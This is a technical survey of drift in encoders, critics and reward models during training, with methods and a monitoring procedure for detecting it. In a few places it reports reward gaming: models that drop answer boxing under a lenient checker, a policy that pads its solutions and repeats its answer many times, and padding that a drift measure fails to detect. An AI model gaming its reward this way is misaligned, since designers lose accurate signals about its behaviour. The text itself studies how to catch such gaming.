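AdaJEPA is the closest test of this problem for agents with world models, but its short episodes gave the encoder little time to change. Image classifiers that learn new classes in stages provide more evidence. Many of them store the average features of each class and assign a new picture to the class with the nearest average. *STABLE* (2026) notes that such a classifier has no trainable weights of its own, so changes in the encoder's parameters directly change its scores. When the encoder trains on later classes, the stored averages for earlier ones become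 outdated.

*Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) estimates how far each stored average should have moved. It runs the new pictures through the encoder before and after training, and shifts each old average by a weighted mean of the changes in nearby features. In *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024) use a toy example to show that this goes wrong when the features rotate or change scale. Their method, which needs no labels or old pictures, uses the new pictures to learn a linear map from the old encoder's features to the new encoder's, then applies that map to the stored averages.

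The table gives the accuracy on all classes after ten stages of training, starting from an untrained network.

| Encoder and stored averages | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen after the first stage (FeTrIL) | 37.0% | 24.4% | 40.7% |
| Encoder frozen after the first stage (FeCAM) | 33.1% | 24.9% | 42.4% |
| Encoder keeps learning, averages unchanged | 40.5% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
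| Encoder keeps learning, averages shifted | 40.6% | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| Encoder keeps learning, averages mapped | 45.4% | 34.2% | 51.4% |

Freezing the encoder did worse than letting the averages go stale, because the encoder had seen only a tenth of the classes when it froze. Gomez-Villa and colleagues note that a frozen encoder can be very competitive when it has learned from a large first stage or from earlier training on other data. When they recomputed the averages from all the old pictures, they recovered much of the lost accuracy. The encoder had therefore kept most of the information about the old classes, but the stored averages no longer matched where it placed them.

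The linear map doesn't recover all of this because it learns only from current pictures and can be wrong about old ones. An agent's policy determines which situations are current, so the map would be least reliable for situations the policy has stopped visiting. *Restoring Forgotten Knowledge in Non-Exemplar Class Incremental Learning through Test-Time Semantic Evolution* (2025) updates the averages using the pictures the classifier receives during use. If an agent updated its reward this way, its own choices would determine the evidence used to correct that reward.

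Errors in the maps can also build up, because each new map starts from the averages that the previous one produced. If every map is off by one degree in the same direction, the score is off by 90 degrees after 90 rounds. Keeping the original encoder and learning a map directly from it to the current encoder each time would prevent this buildup. No map can help if the encoder no longer represents tidiness at all.

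Another remedy is to keep training the head along with the encoder, but this biases the head towards the most recent data. *STABLE* compares trained linear heads with classifiers that choose the class with the nearest stored average, on a sequence of 100 tasks. For three existing methods, accuracy was 27% to 39% with the trained heads and 69% to 73% with the stored averages. Refitting a reward head would need labels from the whole range of situations it has to score, not just recent ones.

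A cost could instead have its own frozen encoder, separate from the one that keeps learning. The agent's world model would then have to predict the frozen encoder's features to score a plan. The cost would keep its meaning, but it could never take into account anything the encoder had not learned to represent before it was frozen.

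## How to measure drift in a critic, cost or reward model

A critic, cost or reward model can stop scoring what its designers intended, whether it is frozen, slowly updated or retrained. In a system with a slow copy, the easiest thing to measure is the gap between the fast learner and the copy, since the training code already stores both. But both can move a long way while the gap stays small and constant.

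### What the gap measures

In the linear model with a constant push, the gap settled at 0.099 and stayed there while the dirt penalty disappeared from both versions. The gap shows how fast the copy is moving, not how far it has moved. Because the copy moves by ε times the gap at each step, its total movement is

y(T) − y(0) = ε × (sum of all the gaps x − y up to step T)

With ε = 0.001, a gap of 0.099 over 10,000 steps adds up to 0.99, nearly the whole penalty. Engineers can therefore recover the distance by adding up the gaps, but only if they record the gap's sign for each parameter, because they can't distinguish noise from a sustained push by the gap's size alone.

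Drift is a change in what the component outputs, and the distance between parameters measures it imperfectly. Some networks give the same outputs after all their weights double, and a small change to a few weights can alter many scores. Close agreement between two networks can also be a sign of failure, as when DINO's student and teacher both collapsed to giving the same output for every input.

### Outputs, accuracy and inputs

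Suppose the designers of the robot vacuum cleaner store 1,000 photographs of rooms before training, along with the reward model's scores. They can later measure three different changes:

- The change in outputs on fixed inputs compares the model's new scores for the stored photographs with its old ones. This needs no labels, but it doesn't show whether the new scores are better or worse.
- The change in accuracy against independent truth compares the model's scores with grades from people who look under the rug.
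- The change in inputs compares the rooms the robot now leaves behind with the stored photographs, for instance by counting lumpy rugs.

A frozen reward model gives the stored photographs the same scores even if its scores for the new rooms are wrong, whereas a critic's outputs should change when the policy improves.

If accuracy falls, the designers can find the cause by testing the old and new versions of the component on both old and new inputs. Here is an invented example:

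| | Stored photographs | Photographs from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 95% correct | 70% correct |
| Current reward model | 94% correct | 71% correct |

The reward model has hardly changed here, so the drop in score comes from the new inputs. If the original model had scored 95% on both sets and the current model had scored 70% on both, the updates would have caused the drop.

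The source of truth also needs checking. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics with a checking program that preferred answers in a marked box but also accepted others. The models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A stricter program prevented this without lowering accuracy.

### Scoring the same trajectories again

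In *Short-to-Long*, Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026) provide a careful protocol for measuring drift on fixed inputs. They trained game-playing agents with four value networks. Three of the networks used a smaller discount factor γ than the fourth and supplied it with features. When a value estimate k steps ahead changes, its effect on the training target is scaled by γ^k, so they expected smaller discount factors to make the targets steadier. At 32 steps, the effect is 21 times smaller for γ = 0.9 than for γ = 0.99.

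To test this on 16 Atari games, they stored two sets of 256 trajectories for each game, each 32 steps long. One set came from a policy that acted at random and the other from a frozen baseline policy. At 51 checkpoints, they recomputed the training targets on the same trajectories. The observations, actions and rewards never changed, so any change in a target came from the network's estimates. Their measure of drift at checkpoint k is

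d(k) = RMS[G_k(i) − G_(k−1)(i)] / SD[G_0(i)]

G_k(i) is the target for stored example i at checkpoint k. RMS is the root mean square over all examples, and SD is the standard deviation of the targets at the first checkpoint.

Suppose four examples start with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, which have a standard deviation of 2.24. At the next checkpoint the scores are 3, 4, 6 and 7. The average is still 5, so tracking only the average would miss the drift. The changes are 1, 0, 0 and −1, which have a root mean square of 0.71. Dividing this by 2.24 gives a d of 0.32.

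This formula measures changes between consecutive checkpoints, so it doesn't distinguish steady drift from jitter. Replacing G_(k−1)(i) with G_0(i) gives the distance from the start, which does. The table shows three ways the four scores might change over 51 checkpoints.

| Change in each score between checkpoints | Consecutive drift | Distance from the start at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Up by 0.5 every time | 0.22 | 11.2 |
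| Up by 0.5, then down by 0.5, and so on | 0.22 | 0 |
| Up or down by 0.5 at random | 0.22 | about 1.6 |

Dividing the distance by the sum of the consecutive changes gives 1 for the steady drift, 0 for the alternation and about 0.14 for the random changes. A ratio that stays near 1 over many checkpoints is a sign of sustained pressure.

Che and colleagues report only changes between consecutive checkpoints. In all 64 pairs of runs, drift was lower with mixed discounts than with a discount of 0.99 throughout. Part of this difference is probably due to the size of the values. With a reward of 1 at every step, the correct value is 4 for γ = 0.75 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so the output of a network that starts near zero must change much more with the larger discount. Dividing drift by the spread at the first checkpoint doesn't remove this effect, because the networks are almost untrained at that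 point. For a reward model, a better divisor would be the spread of its scores once it has passed its first accuracy tests.

The stored trajectories also come from old policies. To cover what the agent learns to do later, designers would have to add a new fixed set from time to time and keep the old sets.

### Ranking can hold while calibration shifts

A reward model may need to rank outputs correctly, to give scores that mean the same thing over time, or both. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a critic on about 563,000 solutions to mathematics problems to predict whether a language model's answer would be correct. They then froze it and used it as the reward for further training, with no access to the correct answers. A solution earned a reward of 1 if the critic's length-corrected score was above 0.5215, and 0 otherwise. They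 chose this cut-off on 512 solutions, where the resulting rewards agreed with a checking program 93.4% of the time.

At a series of steps during training, they scored 1,024 of each run's own solutions with the frozen critic. They measured ranking by the *AUC*, the probability that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC showed no significant trend over about 300 steps in any of the healthy runs, but the cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect solutions moved between 0.33 and 0.64.

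The AUC can't detect such a shift because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three correct solutions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and three incorrect ones score 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2. A cut-off of 0.52 separates them perfectly. If similar solutions from a later policy all score 0.1 higher, the AUC is still 1, but one of the incorrect solutions now gets the reward. At the start of the actual runs, the share of solutions that got the reward was at most one percentage point above the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap was about five points. This did little visible harm, since the resulting model was about as accurate on four test sets as one trained on true labels (41.1% and 41.8%).

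Calibration can shift even more while a critic is still learning. Between steps 200 and 300 of the critic's original training, its average AUC on a fixed collection of solutions rose from 0.923 to 0.930, while the best cut-off for accepting a solution rose from 0.46 to 1.08. With the cut-off fixed at 0.5215, the share of accepted solutions that were correct fell from 80% to 54%.

Ranking got significantly worse in only one run, which used the length-corrected score itself as the reward instead of a yes-or-no decision. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose to 29.2%, then fell to 16.2%, below the starting model's 21.2%. By then, only 2% of the solutions in training finished within the length limit, and the average solution stated its answer 68 times. Yet the AUC fell only from 0.968 to 0.932, which would still look excellent on its own. The randomness of the model's outputs barely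 changed, and the critic's average score stayed close to the share of correct solutions.

The flat AUC in the healthy runs is weaker evidence than it seems. In one of them, the estimated slope was −0.006 per 100 steps, but given the uncertainty it could be about −0.02, twice as steep as in the degenerated run. The test also appears to pool solutions to different problems, so a critic can score well by recognising hard problems. Given only the first 256 tokens of each solution, the critic had a pooled AUC of 0.958, but an AUC of 0.526 on attempts at the same problem. A reward has to distinguish between those attempts, so designers should measure separately how well the critic ranks them.

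Tests also need outputs that the policy actually produced. Li and colleagues truncated longer solutions to try to predict how well the critic would work under a 1,024-token limit. Of the solutions the critic accepted, 88% were correct in this test, but only 21% were correct when the model wrote under the limit.

### Comparing a critic with observed returns

A common measure of how well a critic predicts the rewards or costs that the agent later collects is the *explained variance*:

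1 − Var(return − estimate)/Var(return)

If the returns are 0, 0, 10 and 10 and the critic predicts 1, 1, 9 and 9, the explained variance is 0.96. In Li and colleagues' training run, explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55, and across nine checkpoints it closely followed how well the critic ranked attempts at the same problem. Measuring it takes almost no extra computation, because training already produces the returns and the predictions.

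But explained variance ignores a constant error. Estimates of 6, 6, 14 and 14 also score 0.96, although they are 5 too high on average. Designers who relied on this measure alone could miss the kind of overestimation that Fujimoto and colleagues found in DDPG.

Explained variance also depends on how predictable the outcomes are. At the top of the stairs, where half the clumsy robot's runs end in a fall, the correct estimate is always 5, and a perfect critic has an explained variance of zero. A change in explained variance may therefore come from the environment or the policy. It also can't reveal a fault in the reward model that supplies the returns.

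### Distances between reward functions

Comparing two versions of a reward model score by score can exaggerate the difference, because doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them usually leaves the best policy the same. The same is true of *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. For example, a robot might gain points for approaching its charger and lose them again for leaving.

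EPIC, a distance from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), ignores all three changes. It first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is an average over actions A and states S and S′ drawn independently from fixed distributions. This removes shaping, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, which isn't affected by scale or a constant, and the distance is

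√((1 − ρ)/2)

For example, if the two standard forms give four transitions the values (0, 1, 2, 3) and (10, 12, 14, 16), the distance is 0. If the second list is instead (0, 1, 3, 2), the correlation is 0.8 and the distance is 0.32. In the original experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted how well policies trained on it would perform, even in new environments.

A weakness of EPIC for measuring drift is that its averages combine states that may never follow each other, such as the kitchen floor and the top of a wardrobe. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this tests a learned reward outside its training data, where its values can be inaccurate.

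The other weakness is that two reward functions can be a small distance apart yet favour opposite behaviour. Suppose both give +100 or −100 depending on which way a robot's wheel slips, with equal chances whatever the robot does. One also gives +1 for cleaning and −1 for leaving dirt, and the other does the reverse. Their correlation is 0.9998 and their distance is about 0.01. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC can rule this out. The distances it proposes first average the reward over what the environment actually does after each action. This cancels the wheel's effect, and the two rewards are then as far apart as possible. The averaging requires knowing or estimating the environment's dynamics, which can be hard outside a simulator.

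A change of scale isn't always harmless either. If training maximises reward minus a KL penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, an extra reward for useful intermediate steps made no clear difference to accuracy at weights of up to 1, but lowered it from 25% to 12% at a weight of 5. This happened even though the updates at that weight still pointed almost exactly in the direction that a separate estimate gave for improving accuracy. A distance that ignores scale would be zero between the extra reward at a weight of 1 and the same reward at a weight of 5.

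### Churn after a single update

A training update can also change a network's outputs for inputs that were not in the batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) calls this *churn* and measures it as the average size of the change on a separate reference batch. In the two-state example from Q-learning, an update from the first state raises that state's value from 1 to 1.08. It also raises the second state's value from 2 to 2.16, because both values depend on the same weight. If the second state is the reference batch, the churn is 0.16.

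For small updates, the signed change at a reference input is approximately

step size × (gradient at the reference input · gradient at the training input) × training error

In this example, the product is 0.1 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Churn is therefore large when two inputs share influential parameters and the critic's error is large.

Policies also churn. Tang and Berseth cite a finding by Schaul and colleagues that a single Double DQN update changes the highest-valued action in about 10% of stored states. They argue that churn in the critic and churn in the policy can amplify each other, because churn in the critic changes the policy's updates, which then change the critic's data and targets. Their method, CHAIN, penalizes changes in outputs for inputs outside the batch, and it improved learning in a range of simulated tasks.

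Churn helps find sudden interference but not slow drift, because slow drift changes little at any one update. Policy churn can also exaggerate a problem. If two actions have values of 5.00 and 5.01, a tiny change reverses their order with almost no effect on performance.

### A drift controller for language models

Some systems respond to a drift measurement automatically. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model with a frozen preference model that compares answers on three learned dimensions. These might correspond roughly to qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. For each dimension, they compute its share α of the total variance in scores among answers to the same prompt. Drift is the KL divergence between the current shares and the initial ones:

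D(t) = Σ α(t)·log(α(t)/α(0))

If the shares start at a third each and become 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, D is 0.28. When D exceeds 0.2, a controller reduces the weight on the dimension whose share has grown and increases the other weights. Here, the first correction would change the weights from 1 each to 0.56, 1.22 and 1.22. The controller also multiplies the KL penalty by 1.5, up to 20 times its starting value. Both adjustments fade once D is back below 0.2.

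The preference model never changes, so D measures a change in the answers it scores. The table shows results for five passes through the training data, with preference models of two sizes. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against a reference model, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo and adjusted for answer length.

| Preference model | Controller | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
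|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.4 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 43.9 | 39.3 |
| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.6 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.7 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

By the fifth pass, the controller improved results by 10.9 points with the smaller preference model and 8.7 with the larger one. A comparison that ended after two passes would have shown no benefit or slight harm.

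It is less clear that the drift measure caused the improvement. With the larger preference model and no controller, performance had dropped by the end of the third pass, when D was 0.11. A controller with a threshold of 0.4 still did 2.8 points better than none at that stage. D may have briefly exceeded the threshold during the pass, or the runs may have differed by chance. Umer and colleagues also switch the reweighting and the stronger KL penalty on and off together, so the penalty alone might account for much of the gain.

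The measure can also fail to detect padding that the policy has fully adopted. Padding adds to the variance when only some answers contain it. Once every answer contains the same padding, that variance disappears and D may fall.

The threshold also can't be very low. At 0.05, the score after three passes was 52.4, slightly below the 52.8 without a controller. Umer and colleagues suggest that at that threshold the controller was undoing useful changes along with harmful ones.

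### A monitoring procedure

Before training, designers should store:

- the whole component, including any encoder that supplies its inputs
- at least two fixed sets of inputs, one of ordinary behaviour and one of rare or deceptive cases, such as dirt under a rug
- the component's scores for those inputs, with independent labels
- some labelled examples for graders to judge again later, in case their own standards change
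- results from a few short runs with different random seeds, to show how much scores vary by chance

At each checkpoint, they can then take these steps:

1. Score the stored inputs again, and compute both the change since the last checkpoint and the distance from the start.
2. Take a random sample of the current policy's outputs and get independent labels for it. For a critic, use the returns that followed.
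3. Test ranking among attempts at the same task, and separately test whether the scores or cut-offs still mean the same thing.
4. Compare the sample with the stored inputs in length, completion rate and any known trick.
5. Score the sample with the original component too, then keep it as another fixed set.

The number of labels limits how small a difference these tests can detect. If the reward and the labels disagree on about 7% of outputs, 512 independent labels are enough to estimate the difference between the rewarded share and the correct share to within about two percentage points. That would reveal the five-point excess in Li and colleagues' runs, but not a one-point excess.

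| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for stored inputs jitter but stay near their starting values | Noise | Average the component or slow its updates |
| A critic's scores move and match the new returns | The critic is following the policy | Let it continue |
| A reward model's scores move steadily away from unchanged labels | Sustained pressure | Restore an earlier checkpoint, then add an anchor or independent labels |
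| Ranking holds, but too many or too few outputs pass the cut-off | Lost calibration | Refit the cut-off or scale on new labels |
| Ranking holds on stored inputs but fails on current ones | The policy has reached cases the component can't judge | Pause the policy, label those cases and retrain the component |
| Every test looks normal, but performance on a separate task falls | The labels miss the problem, or the reward has the wrong weight | Stop training and read the outputs |
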